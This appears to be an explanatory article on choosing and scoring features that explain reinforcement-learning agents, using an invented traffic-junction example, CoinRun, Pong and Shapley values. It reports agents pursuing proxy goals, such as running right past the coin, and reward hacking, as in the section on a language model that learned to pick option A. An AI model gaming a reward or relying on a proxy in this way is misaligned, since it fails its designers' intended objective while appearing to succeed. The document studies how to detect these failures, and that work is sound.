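# Choosing which features explain a learned agent and scoring their importance against the intended objective

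## What a learned agent observes, and what it may have learned to pursue

A feature-based explanation of a learned agent names the parts of the agent's input on which its behaviour depends. The agent may be a program that plays a video game, drives a car or looks things up on the web. Its designers choose how to score its behaviour, and a training procedure searches for behaviour that scores well, usually storing the result in a neural network whose millions of numbers nobody can interpret directly. People want explanations partly to understand what such agents do, and partly to check whether they do it for the right reasons. Checking the reasons is harder, because an agent can act correctly throughout training while relying on the wrong part of its input.

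### Observation, action, reward

Most agents of this kind are trained by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. At each step, the agent receives an observation and takes an action, and the environment then returns a numerical reward and the next observation. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) distinguishes the observation from the full state of the environment, which the agent often observes only in part, as when a parked van hides a pedestrian from a driver.

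A feature is one variable of an observation, or something computed from the observation. A camera picture of 128 by 128 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, contains 49,152 numbers, and each of them is a feature. The position of an object in the picture is also a feature, as is a yes/no statement such as "there is a wall to the right".

The policy is the learned rule that maps an observation to an action, or to probabilities of actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, the sum of rewards over an episode. Later rewards usually count for less, so the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.999, a reward of 10 received 100 steps from now counts for about 9.05.

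An invented example illustrates these terms. An agent drives a car up to a junction and observes two features, L and C. L is whether the traffic light is green or red, and C is whether the car ahead moves. The agent can go or wait, and its designers intend it to go at green and wait at red. (A separate braking system keeps the distance to the car ahead, so the light alone determines which action is correct.) Each episode is a single decision, with reward 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. In training, the light is green half the time and red half the time, and the car ahead always moves at green and stands still at red.

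Suppose training produces a policy that reads only C. The agent goes when the car ahead moves and waits when the car ahead stands still. Every decision it makes in training is correct, and its return is always 1. If the car ahead later runs a red light, the agent will follow it through.

### What the reward scores, what the designers want, what the agent does

The training reward is the signal that training maximises. The intended objective is what the designers want achieved, whether they write it as a test, a property or a second reward. An agent is aligned to the extent that it pursues the intended objective. The goal that the agent's behaviour actually serves may differ from both.

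If the designers of the junction agent had rewarded short journey times, running red lights would have increased its reward, and an agent that ran them would have pursued its training reward faithfully. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses the established name for this, specification gaming, in which the reward itself has a flaw that the designers did not foresee. The junction reward as described has no flaw, because it is 1 exactly when the agent does what the light requires. The problem is what the policy does when L and C disagree, which never happened in training. This failure is called goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but applies them to a goal other than the intended one, although every reward it received in training was correct.

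Shah and colleagues consider an agent's behaviour consistent with a goal if one can view it as doing that task well. The agent need not represent the goal internally or desire it. They also require the agent to be capable of the intended task in the new situation, since otherwise its failure there is incompetence.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) offers a statistical version of the same distinction. It compares how probable an agent's path is under a model of a goal-seeker with some unknown goal and under a model of a "device" that merely reacts to the cell in front of it. In a 20-by-20 grid, paths that ran to where the goal used to be had a negative log-probability of 14.1 under the goal-seeking model and 30 under the device model (lower means more probable). For a policy that had memorised one route and otherwise wandered, the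 figures were 72 and 69, so the device model fitted slightly better. However, the researchers generated these paths by rule, and they acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes intractable in large environments. With realistic agents, people mostly infer the goal from how the agent behaves when something changes.

### CoinRun

The 2021–2022 experiment that made the idea concrete used CoinRun, a simple platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level, dodges obstacles and collects a single coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so designers can train an agent on as many different ones as they like.

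Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps, always with the coin at the right-hand end beside a wall. The variety matters because an agent that had memorised a few sequences of moves would fail on new levels. They then tested it on levels where the coin lay at a random reachable spot. The agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

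It is hard to tell how completely the agent ignored the coin, because a character running right will bump into some coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, reports that a baseline agent got the coin in 55.5% of randomised levels, and that a standard agent trained as above did only 3.63 percentage points better. This small gain suggests that the coin had a very small but nonzero influence on the standard agent, although its success rate of about 59%, taken alone, would suggest an agent that goes for coins and often fails. An agent's dependence on a feature is generally a matter of degree.

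Being at the right-hand end was a proxy feature for the coin. A proxy feature occurs together with the feature that matters during training but can stop doing so later. At the junction, C is a proxy for L. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a study of robots that follow spoken or written instructions, gives a formal definition in which an irrelevant visual cue shares information with the task during training, and the faulty policy responds to the cue where it should respond to the instruction.

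After the coin test, the agent's proxy for the coin could still have been moving right or reaching the end wall. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and in all 114 cases where the agent reached it, the agent passed through and kept going right. The critic, the network that estimates future return during training, had learned a different proxy, with estimates that peaked just before the wall.

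Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour proxies that are simpler to detect than the intended goal, or that provide more frequent guidance on the way to it. This may explain why an agent rewarded for the coin would learn to "move right" instead, since that proxy is plausibly both. Their conjecture is about training in general and does not determine which proxy a given agent will learn. In one of their mazes, an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape.

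Later work has shown that behaviour outside training tends to be orderly and depends on training history. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes and tested each on 276 pairings of objects. For about 90% of held-out pairs, a single ranking of objects per agent correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Features rewarded in an early stage of training continued to attract agents after a later stage rewarded something else. Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour, the reverse of the yellow gem result, although both teams trained convolutional networks with the same algorithm. Brown and Young trained only one agent per training history, so any single ranking warrants caution. The disagreement is still a good reason to measure which feature an agent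 uses rather than guess it from the type of network.

### Why a high return does not identify the feature

The junction is small enough to count every possibility. There are four combinations of L and C, and a policy that always acts the same way on the same observation must assign "go" or "wait" to each, which makes 16 policies. Training contains only two of the combinations. It therefore fixes two of the four choices and leaves the others free, so that four policies earn a perfect return:

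| Policy | Green, car moves (in training) | Red, car stands (in training) | Green, car stands (never seen) | Red, car moves (never seen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads L only | go | wait | go | wait |
| Reads C only | go | wait | wait | go |
| Goes only if the light is green and the car moves | go | wait | wait | wait |
| Goes if the light is green or the car moves | go | wait | go | go |

Further training on the same two combinations cannot separate these four policies, because their returns are equal. Only the policy that reads L alone meets the intended objective in all four columns.

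This can happen even when the features do not agree perfectly. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version. Suppose returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and α is the share of training situations in which pursuing the proxy can reduce the return under the intended objective. A policy that follows the proxy in those situations and does as well as possible everywhere else loses at most 1 in each of them, so its average return is at most α below the best possible. Real training stops somewhat short of the best possible return, and if that shortfall is at least α, training can stop at the proxy policy. If the light and the car ahead disagreed in 1% of the junction agent's training, the policy that reads C would average 0.99, and a developer might well mistake the missing 0.01 for noise.

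The theorem shows that this can happen, but not how often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three grid worlds. In two of them, ordinary training kept producing agents that followed the proxy until the proxy conflicted with the intended goal in about 10% of levels. In the third, 1% was enough to prevent this. Langosco and colleagues had earlier found that agents in CoinRun improved greatly once 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. These thresholds do not carry over from one environment to another.

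Language models trained by reinforcement learning show the same ambiguity. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, trained models on multiple-choice mathematics problems whose correct answer was always option A. The rewards were all correct, but a model could earn them equally well by solving the problem or by picking A. On 135 new problems with the positions shuffled, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, picked A about 99% of the time and got roughly 26% right. The same model trained with shuffled answers got about 67% right. Larger models of the same family kept high accuracy under the same biased training. The same reward was therefore compatible with policies that relied on different features, and the shuffled test was needed to tell them apart.

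Even a changed test can miss the difference if it scores only the outcome. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained a language-model agent on factual questions that carried an irrelevant index label and usually called for a web search, mixed with mathematics problems that carried no label. Adding the label to new mathematics problems raised the rate of needless searches from 0.9% to 40.1%, while accuracy fell only from 84.4% to 83.0%. With a different cue, accuracy fell by about twelve points, so the problem sometimes shows up in accuracy, but not reliably.

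### Scoring features and choosing a few

Since no one can identify the feature from the return alone, someone has to examine the features. This means giving each one an importance score, which measures how much the action, the return or the intended outcome changes when one withholds or alters that feature. It also means choosing a few features to show. A person can quickly inspect the junction agent's two features but can't usefully inspect 49,152 pixel values, and a long list of small scores would make the one that matters hard to find.

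The usual definition of the scoring task is narrower than alignment requires. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) describes feature-importance explanations as identifying the features that affect an agent's choice of action. Such an explanation would correctly report that C drives the junction agent. The scoring must include the intended objective separately, because that objective determines whether the agent's reliance on C is a defect.

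Milani and colleagues observe that these agents are often hard to use in the real world because their behavior is difficult to verify and predict. Developers, auditors and operators each need something different from an explanation. A developer can still change the agent, so if C scores high, she needs to add cars that run red lights and cars that stall at green to the training data. An auditor usually cannot retrain the agent and may never have seen the training data, but he has to decide whether the agent's good record is evidence that it obeys traffic lights. An operator already has the agent on the road and needs a short list of readings to watch. At this junction, she should watch for moments when the light is red and the car ahead starts to move.

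## Turning raw observations into candidate features

In the junction example, the features were already given: the traffic light L and the car ahead C. A real car receives camera images, so someone has to decide whether to explain its driving in terms of pixels, objects such as the traffic light, relations between objects, or yes/no statements such as "the light is green". This choice limits the later scoring, because only the chosen features can receive a score. For example, Shapley values, a common scoring method, divide the credit for an outcome only among those features.

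### Pixels, objects, relations and statements

A camera-driven agent receives pixels, so a description in pixels leaves nothing out and requires no judgement about what matters. But people can't read such a description, because no single pixel means "green light". The light moves across the picture as a car approaches it. With tens of thousands of pixels as features, some will also match almost any record of decisions by chance.

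An object description replaces the picture with a short list of objects and their properties, such as a traffic light with its colour and position, and a car with its position and size. The list is readable, but it depends on the program that finds the objects, and it leaves out anything that is not an object, such as fog or a wet road. Comparing objects gives relations, such as the distance to the car ahead and whether that gap is closing. Many decisions depend on a relation rather than on either object alone. But the number of relations grows quickly, since ten objects form 45 pairs, and each pair has a distance, a relative speed and so on.

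Yes/no statements are the easiest to read and count, but they discard the most information. For example, "The car ahead moves" has to be true or false of a car creeping forward at walking pace, so whoever writes the statement has to choose the speed at which it becomes true.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) describes the same tension for programs that extract objects from images. Extracting too much adds noise and raises the risk that the agent learns a shortcut, while compressing too much may discard details the task requires. The paper's method, OCCAM, is a compromise that masks out the background and gives the agent only the objects' pixels.

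A designer or task expert usually lists the candidate features. The effect of their judgement depends on whether the list restricts the agent or only the explanation of the agent.

### Concept bottlenecks and the paddle in Pong

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) restricted their agents with concept bottlenecks, which are stages in a model that all information has to pass through as named concepts. These agents, called SCoBots, have several bottlenecks in a row and play Atari video games, a standard test for reinforcement learning.

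A program first lists each on-screen object's category, present and previous position, size, colour and orientation. In these experiments, the program read the objects almost perfectly from the game's memory, which is easier than finding them in a picture. A fixed set of functions then computes relations, such as the horizontal and vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one. A person can then remove objects, properties, relations or even actions that seem irrelevant to the game. A small neural network learns to play from whatever remains. Finally, an algorithm called VIPER fits a decision tree to the network's choices. The tree, a series of threshold questions that ends in an action, becomes the policy. In a skiing game, for instance, the agent steered right because the left flag was more than 15 pixels away horizontally.

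The relations matter mainly for keeping the policy readable. When Delfosse and colleagues removed them, the tree-based agents did worse on six of nine games, while agents that kept the neural network did noticeably worse on only one. Unlike a neural network, a decision tree cannot compute a distance from two positions internally.

In Pong, a table tennis game, the agent controls one of two paddles. When Delfosse and colleagues read the tree of an agent trained without pruning, they found that it chose its moves by the vertical distance between its own paddle and the enemy's, and largely ignored the ball. The game makes the enemy's paddle follow the ball with a small delay, which nobody seems to have noticed before. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the heights of the enemy's paddle and the ball was 99.6%. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle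 a more reliable guide. The enemy's paddle is therefore a proxy for the ball, just as C is a proxy for L at the junction.

Agents that learned from pixels had the same problem, but nobody could detect it by inspecting their networks. When Delfosse and colleagues made the enemy in Pong invisible while it kept playing, both the pixel agents and the unpruned SCoBots fell to the level of random play. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that matter for a decision, had marked the ball and both paddles, which seemed consistent with sensible play. The maps correctly showed that the enemy's paddle mattered, but a map of pixels can't show that the agent was using it to locate the ball.

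Performance also fell in a version of the game where the enemy stays visible but stands still after returning the ball, so that its position no longer tracks the ball on its way to the agent. Hiding the paddle creates a picture the agent has never seen, but this second result makes unfamiliarity a less plausible explanation for the failure.

Pruning the enemy from the list of objects and retraining corrected the shortcut. The new agent could play both ordinary Pong and the version with the invisible enemy. In ordinary Pong it scored 17.5, against 17.2 for the unpruned agent and 16.4 for the pixel agent. For reference, humans score 14.6 and random play scores −20.7. The three agents' scores differ by no more than the variation between runs, so the ordinary score would not have revealed the shortcut or its removal.

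Pruning can also lower an agent's score. In Boxing, the pruned agent scored 69.0 and the unpruned one 97.1. The experts had removed previous positions, speed and velocity, which carried most of the information about movement, but Delfosse and colleagues did not test whether this caused the lower score. In Seaquest, a submarine game, however, the guided agent scored more than twice as much as the unguided one. Neither result is precise, because each agent was trained only three times, but people evidently do not always know which features an agent can do without.

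In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) later tested trained agents, including some that used object features, on altered Atari games, most of which had been made easier. In one, the player has to get a chicken across a motorway where all the cars have stopped. About 130 people practised the original games and then tried the altered ones, and their performance rose on 13 of 15 games. Every type of agent did worse overall. The SCoBots lost the least, about 20% on a scale that adjusts for expert human scores. Colour changes had very little effect on agents that used objects, but most gameplay changes still caused large losses. Describing the screen as objects can remove a shortcut that depends on colour or background, but a shortcut that depends on another object, as in Pong, remains unless someone finds that object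 and deletes it.

### Policy graphs and intentions

A policy graph summarises a record of an agent's behaviour without changing the agent. Someone first chooses a few yes/no questions about the observations. Observations with the same answers to every question are merged into one state. The graph then stores how often the agent took each action in each state and which state came next.

Suppose the junction agent, which reads only C, drives on real roads where other drivers are less orderly than in training. An invented log of 200 observations might look like this:

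| Light | Car ahead | Times observed | Times the agent went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Moves | 90 | 90 |
| Green | Stands | 10 | 0 |
| Red | Moves | 5 | 5 |
| Red | Stands | 95 | 0 |

If the only statement is "the light is green", the four rows merge into two states. The agent goes at 90 of 100 greens and 5 of 100 reds, so it looks like a driver who usually obeys traffic lights. If the only statement is "the car ahead moves", the agent goes in all 95 cases where the statement is true and in none of the 105 where it is false, so the graph built from the same log describes an agent that follows the car ahead.

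Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, extended these graphs to purposes, in work that they also took to the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents in 2025. A person proposes a desire d, which consists of a set of states S_d and an action a_d that would fulfil the desire in any of those states. The agent's intention to fulfil d from state s is the probability that it will reach such a state and take the action there:

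I_d(s) = Σ P(p) × P(a_d | last state of p)

The sum is over every path p from s to a state in S_d, except paths that fulfil the desire on the way. P(p) is the product of the path's step probabilities, P(s′, a | s), which come from the counts.

For the junction agent, suppose the desire is "go at green" and the states describe only the light. We also assume that whenever the agent waits, the light has changed by the next observation. Starting at red, the agent waits with probability 0.95, the light turns green, and the agent goes with probability 0.9, so this path contributes 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. The agent may instead wait at green, wait through another red and then go, which adds 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.081. With all the longer paths included, the intention is about 0.945 at red and 0.994 at green.

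A user then sets a commitment threshold, the lowest value at which she would say that the agent intends something. At 0.9 she would say it intends to obey the light in both states, and at 0.95 only at green. A low threshold explains more of the behaviour but produces more false explanations. Changing the threshold does not help with the main problem, that the agent does not respond to the light at all. Adding the statement about the car ahead would make this obvious, because the agent always goes at "red, car moves" and never at "green, car stands".

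A high intention can also arise because the environment makes the desire easy to fulfil. Montese (2026) points out in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, a summary of doctoral research that applies these graphs to real driving data, that the formula mixes what the agent tends to choose with what its surroundings make possible. She proposes comparing the intention with a "potential intention", the highest value the agent could reach if it could choose every action until the desire was fulfilled. At the junction this is 1, since an agent that always waits at red and goes at green is certain to fulfil the desire. The comparison would show that the agent falls slightly short of 1, but would not explain why.

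Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested their method on Overcooked, a game in which two agents share a kitchen and deliver onion soup. They proposed three desires, such as serving soup, which an agent fulfils by using the serving counter while holding soup. In a kitchen that keeps the two agents in separate areas, one agent was never able to fulfil any of the three. Explaining its behaviour would require a better desire, or a new statement in which to express one. Similarly, a user who has only the statement "the car ahead moves" cannot express the desire to go when the light is green.

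Each added statement can double the number of states, and the record of behaviour has to cover them all, so statements can't be added indefinitely. In the junction log, the most revealing state, "red, car moves", has only five observations. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues note that the states most in need of explanation are often rare. They let anyone propose statements, including the person who wants the explanation, and expect experts to need fewer attempts than laypeople. Whoever proposes the statements can then use the calculated scores to judge whether to try again.

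### Logic rules and feature coverage

Statements can also serve as the conditions of rules. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) recorded what trained agents observed and did, then translated each observation into user-defined statements. A program then searched for the shortest set of rules that accounted for the recorded actions. A typical rule has the form "load if you are carrying nothing and there is a requested shelf here".

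One measure of a feature's importance is its feature coverage, the fraction of the rules' conditions that mention the feature. If three of a rule set's ten conditions concern shelves, the coverage of shelves is 30%. One can calculate coverage for the whole rule set or only for the rules that lead to a particular action.

The difference matters in their warehouse task, in which two agents fetch requested shelves from a grid holding 32 shelves. The statement that a requested shelf lies in a certain direction and at a certain distance was far more important for the action "load" than its average over the whole policy suggested. Averaging over actions understates the importance of a feature that matters greatly for one of them, which is most dangerous when that action is rare but consequential. For example, a car may brake for pedestrians in only a tiny fraction of its decisions.

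Veronese and colleagues base their finding on averages over repeated training runs, so the contrast may not appear in every set of rules. In the set they print from their best run, the shelf statement makes up a third of the conditions both overall (8 of 24) and for loading (2 of 6), leaving out purely numerical comparisons.

More importantly, coverage describes the rules, which may describe the agent poorly. Veronese and colleagues check this with an activation rate, the share of an agent's actions that the rules would also have produced. In the warehouse, it rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end. The rules for loading were the most reliable, but the full rule set still didn't account for most of the agents' actions. A feature with low coverage might matter a great deal in the behaviour that the rules miss.

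They also tested the features by changing values inside the conditions, such as "carrying a requested shelf" to "carrying an unrequested shelf", and measuring how far the activation rate fell. The agent's own load and the requested shelves mattered most. The other agent's position mattered least, so they suggest that one could drop it from the list. This again tests the rules rather than the agent, so dropping the feature from an explanation is safe only if the rules match the agent well.

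### Features that nobody thought of

Hand-picked features can hide what an explanation is meant to find. In Pong, the tree exposed the shortcut because the features included the enemy's paddle. If someone had explained a pixel agent using only the ball and the agent's own paddle, rules such as "move up if the ball is above you" would have fitted its behaviour very well, because the enemy's paddle follows the ball so closely. But those rules would have been wrong about why the agent moved.

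The objection has less force against SCoBots, because a SCoBot cannot act on a feature missing from its list. If the list is bad, the agent plays badly, and someone is likely to notice. With policy graphs and logic rules, the agent still receives everything the list omits, so a bad list doesn't affect how it plays. In another of Veronese and colleagues' tasks, a car crosses an intersection and observes the positions, speeds and headings of up to fifteen vehicles, but the statements for the rules use only positions. The rules did rather poorly at capturing the action of keeping a constant speed. Veronese and colleagues explain that keeping a low speed is quite different from keeping a high one. None of their statements includes speed, which may well be part of the problem.

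One reply is to keep the short list but check it against the full observation. The junction agent went at 90 green lights and waited at 10 others. If it always acts the same way on the same observation, something other than the light must affect its decisions. The inference is weaker for an agent that chooses partly at random. The check needs observations in which the listed features stay the same and the rest of the picture changes. In training, the agent went at every green light and waited at every red one, so a list containing only L would have passed.

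An agent with a concept bottleneck can include a similar check. Some designs have a residual channel, which carries unnamed information past the concepts to the part that selects the action. If the agent does much better with the channel open, the list of concepts is incomplete. Delfosse and colleagues leave this channel out because whatever passes through it is unreadable. That is reasonable for the finished agent, but it removes a useful test of the list.

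Alternatively, a program can discover the features or the groups. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) describes an algorithm that starts with one group of observations per action. It then repeatedly splits a group on the yes/no feature that makes the most difference to the agent's predicted return, until no feature makes much difference within any group. On the junction agent's training data, it would stop at once with one group for "go" and one for "wait", because the predicted return is the same throughout each group. L and C agree in both groups, and automatic grouping is no better than a person at separating features that always agree in the data.

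Bekkemoen and Langseth (2023), in *ASAP*, group observations by which features the agent depends on. They object that writing statements by hand is laborious and becomes difficult in complex environments. Their method learns a weight between 0 and 1 for each feature, called its attention, and uses it to mix the observed value with a baseline value that stands for the feature's absence:

masked value = attention × observed value + (1 − attention) × baseline value

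Training adjusts the weights so that the agent behaves on the masked observation as it did on the original. A penalty on the total attention lowers weights where this can be done without changing the agent's behavior, and another term groups observations with similar weights. In Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, the method found a group of states in which the agent accelerated left based only on the car's velocity, not its position.

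The method should identify C when applied to the junction agent with "red, car stands" as the baseline. When the light is green and the car ahead moves, resetting L to red leaves the agent's action unchanged, so the attention on L can fall to 0. Resetting C makes the agent wait, so the attention on C has to stay high. This works even though L and C always agreed in training, because masking creates combinations that were missing from the training data. But when the car ahead stands still, C is already at its baseline value, and the attention on both features can fall to 0 although the agent still relies on C. The attention therefore depends on the baseline. Bekkemoen and Langseth use the state in which an episode starts.

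People still make some of the choices when features are discovered automatically. Topin and Veloso's method requires yes/no features to split on, and Bekkemoen and Langseth use a few quantities that people already understand, such as position and velocity. Programs can also create their own statements by choosing thresholds, but a statement like "sugar is high" is of little use if the cut-off is arbitrary. For an agent that sees through a camera, someone still has to supply the program that turns pixels into quantities, and methods that start from that program's output can't use anything it fails to extract.

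## Scoring how much actions and return depend on a feature

Scoring a feature means comparing the agent with and without it, but most policies can't run with a feature missing. The junction agent needs a value for both the light L and the car ahead C, so withholding L means replacing its value with something else, and the score depends on the replacement.

A feature's score also depends on whether the method measures the probability of an action, the return the agent collects, or a prediction of that return. A feature can matter a great deal for one of these and not at all for another.

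### Ways to withhold a feature

The simplest way is to replace the feature with a fixed value, such as a black pixel or the feature's average. This takes little compute, but the choice of value is somewhat arbitrary. A feature that already has that value scores 0, as with Bekkemoen and Langseth's baseline.

An overall draw replaces the feature with its value in a randomly chosen past observation, regardless of the other features' values. In the junction agent's training, the car ahead moved half the time, so a withheld C becomes "moves" in half the draws and "stands" in the rest. Averaging the agent's response over many draws avoids relying on one arbitrary value. But some draws will pair a green light with a standing car, a combination that never occurred in training.

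A consistent draw uses only past observations that match the features still known. If the light is green, the car is moving in every matching observation, so C is always set to "moves". The agent never receives an unfamiliar combination, but withholding C has no effect because its value can be inferred from the light.

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, prefer methods that leave the trained agent unchanged over training a new agent without the feature. They argue that the new agent would solve a different problem and might act quite differently from the original.

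### Shapley values

Withholding features one at a time misses features that can substitute for each other. Suppose an agent goes if the light is green or the car ahead moves. When both are true, withholding either one leaves the action unchanged, because the other is enough. Both features would score 0, even though they are the only features the agent uses. Avoiding this requires withholding features in combination and dividing the credit among them.

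In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing credit among players who cooperate in a game. Beechey and colleagues illustrate it with a parliament of 100 members, in which two parties hold 49 seats each and a third holds 2. Any two parties together have a majority. If the parties join a coalition one at a time in random order, the second to join always creates the majority. Each party is second in a third of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, despite the difference in seats.

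For an agent, the features take the place of the parties. Let v(S) be the quantity of interest when the agent has only the features in the set S. With n features in total, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum is over every set S of the other features, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is what feature i adds to S. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With only two features, the formula reduces to an average of two differences:

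φ_L = ½ × [v(L) − v(none)] + ½ × [v(L and C) − v(C)]

Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy four conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the difference between knowing all the features and knowing none.
- Linearity: if an agent follows one policy 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, its scores are the same 70/30 mixture of the two policies' scores.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set get the same score.
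- Nullity: a feature that adds nothing to any set scores 0.

Nullity does not seem to follow from the other three conditions, although Beechey and colleagues say it does. Giving every feature an equal share of the total satisfies those three conditions but also gives a share to features that add nothing.

The axioms determine a unique set of scores only after v is defined. They do not specify how to withhold a feature, and in the junction example this choice changes the answer completely.

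### The light and the car

Take the junction agent that reads only C, at a moment when the light is green and the car ahead moves. It goes with probability 1. The probability with fewer features depends on the type of draw:

| Features known | Probability of going, consistent draws | Probability of going, overall draws |
|---|---|---|
| L and C | 1 | 1 |
| L only | 1 | 0.5 |
| C only | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |

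With consistent draws, the light scores ½ × (1 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.25. The car scores 0.25 by the same calculation. The light gets half the credit although the policy never reads it. This does not violate nullity, because knowing that the light is green makes the agent more likely to go, raising the probability from 0.5 to 1.

With overall draws, the light scores ½ × (0.5 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0, and the car scores ½ × (1 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. These scores correctly identify the car as the feature the policy uses. But the calculation relies on the agent's responses to "green, car stands" and "red, car moves", two combinations that did not occur in training.

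Applying the same calculation to all four policies with a perfect training return shows what each type of draw can distinguish. When the calculation withholds both features, it draws both values from the same past observation.

| Policy | L and C, consistent draws | L and C, overall draws |
|---|---|---|
| Reads L only | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.5 and 0 |
| Reads C only | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0 and 0.5 |
| Goes only if the light is green and the car moves | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
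| Goes if the light is green or the car moves | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

Consistent draws can't distinguish any of these policies, because they use only situations in which all four act alike. Overall draws distinguish the policy that reads L from the one that reads C, but not the "and" policy from the "or" policy, although only the "or" policy will follow another car through a red light. The values of v differ for these two policies, since knowing L alone gives a probability of 0.5 for the "and" policy and 1 for the "or" policy, but the Shapley value averages this difference away.

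### The case for each kind of draw

The main argument for overall draws is that a feature the policy does not read always scores 0. Someone who wants to know whether the agent relies on the light or on the car needs this property.

Beechey and colleagues mostly use consistent draws, for three reasons. First, consistent draws produce the policy closest to the original in mean squared error, among all policies that use only the known features. Second, overall draws can create observations that match no valid state, and it is unclear what an agent's response to them means. Third, they argue that neural networks tend to use every feature a little, so the guarantee that overall draws give unread features a score of zero would rarely apply.

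Their last reason is weak, since a feature that the network barely uses would still score close to 0 with overall draws, which is almost as informative. The concern about invalid observations is more serious, but it depends on whether a combination is impossible or merely absent from training. A noughts-and-crosses board with seven crosses and no noughts can't occur in a game, so an agent's move on it reveals little. A car that runs a red light can occur, and the agent's response to it is what an auditor most needs to know. (With camera images there is a further risk that the altered picture looks like neither case to the network.)

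Scoring with consistent draws instead measures how much a feature helps someone predict the agent's action. An operator who sees only the traffic light can predict the junction agent's action perfectly as long as other drivers obey the light. A score of 0.25 for the light is reasonable in this sense, but it would be misleading as evidence that the agent obeys traffic lights.

More varied data helps, but perhaps less than expected. The light and the car disagreed in 15 of the 200 observations logged on real roads. When the light is green and the car moves, consistent draws from that log give the light a score of about 0.21, still 40% of the credit, and the car about 0.31. Overall draws give the light 0 and the car 0.525, and the agent has now seen every combination that the calculation uses.

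### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

Beechey and colleagues' framework, SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning), applies the same formula to three quantities, each with its own definition of v(S).

For behaviour, v(S) is the probability of a chosen action when the agent knows only the features in S, as in the junction calculation. If the action is continuous, such as the force on a joint, v(S) is the average action instead.

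For outcomes, v(S) is the expected return if the agent must choose its action using only the features in S whenever it is in the state being explained, but observes all features in every other state. This isolates how much the features matter in that one state.

For predictions, v(S) is the average predicted return over all states that match the known features. The agent behaves the same way regardless of which features the observer knows.

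Their example is a car that follows road signs showing the direction and distance of its destination. At the first junction, the sign points right and gives 10 miles, and the car turns right. At the second, the sign points left and gives 2 miles, and the car turns left and arrives. Each turn costs 1 and arriving earns 10, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. Either part of the sign is enough to identify the junction, so direction and distance always get equal scores under consistent draws:

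| Quantity | Score of each feature at the first junction | Score of each feature at the second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (probability of the turn taken) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Outcome (return) | 0 | 2.5 |
| Prediction (estimated return) | −0.25 | 0.25 |

The sign affects which way the car turns at both junctions. At the first, both turns lead to the destination by routes of equal length, so the sign doesn't affect the return. At the second, a wrong turn takes the car off the map for a return of −1. Without either feature, the car turns the wrong way there half the time and averages a return of 4 instead of 9, and the two features share the difference of 5. The prediction scores reflect only that the first junction is further from the destination. An observer who knows neither feature would predict a return of 8.5, the average of 8 and 9, and either feature corrects the prediction to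 8 at the first junction or 9 at the second.

The features can also rank differently for each quantity. In Taxi, a standard test task, an agent drives around a grid to pick up and deliver a passenger. Beechey and colleagues explain a moment when the taxi is driving south towards the passenger. For behaviour, the passenger's location matters most, and the taxi's horizontal and vertical positions matter about equally. For the return, the horizontal position matters more than the vertical one. For the predicted return, the vertical position and the passenger's location both score negatively, probably because the taxi has not yet reached the passenger's row or picked them up.

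Prediction scores can be 0 even for the most important features. An agent that plays noughts and crosses perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so its expected return is 0 from every position. In one position, the agent has to block the opponent's winning move. The opponent's two marks get the highest outcome scores, but every prediction score is 0 because no mark helps to predict a return that never varies. The junction agent's return in training never varies either, so with consistent draws both L and C would get a prediction score of 0. Several earlier studies applied Shapley values to an agent's estimate of its return. Beechey and colleagues point out that such scores don't explain what the agent does or what it achieves.

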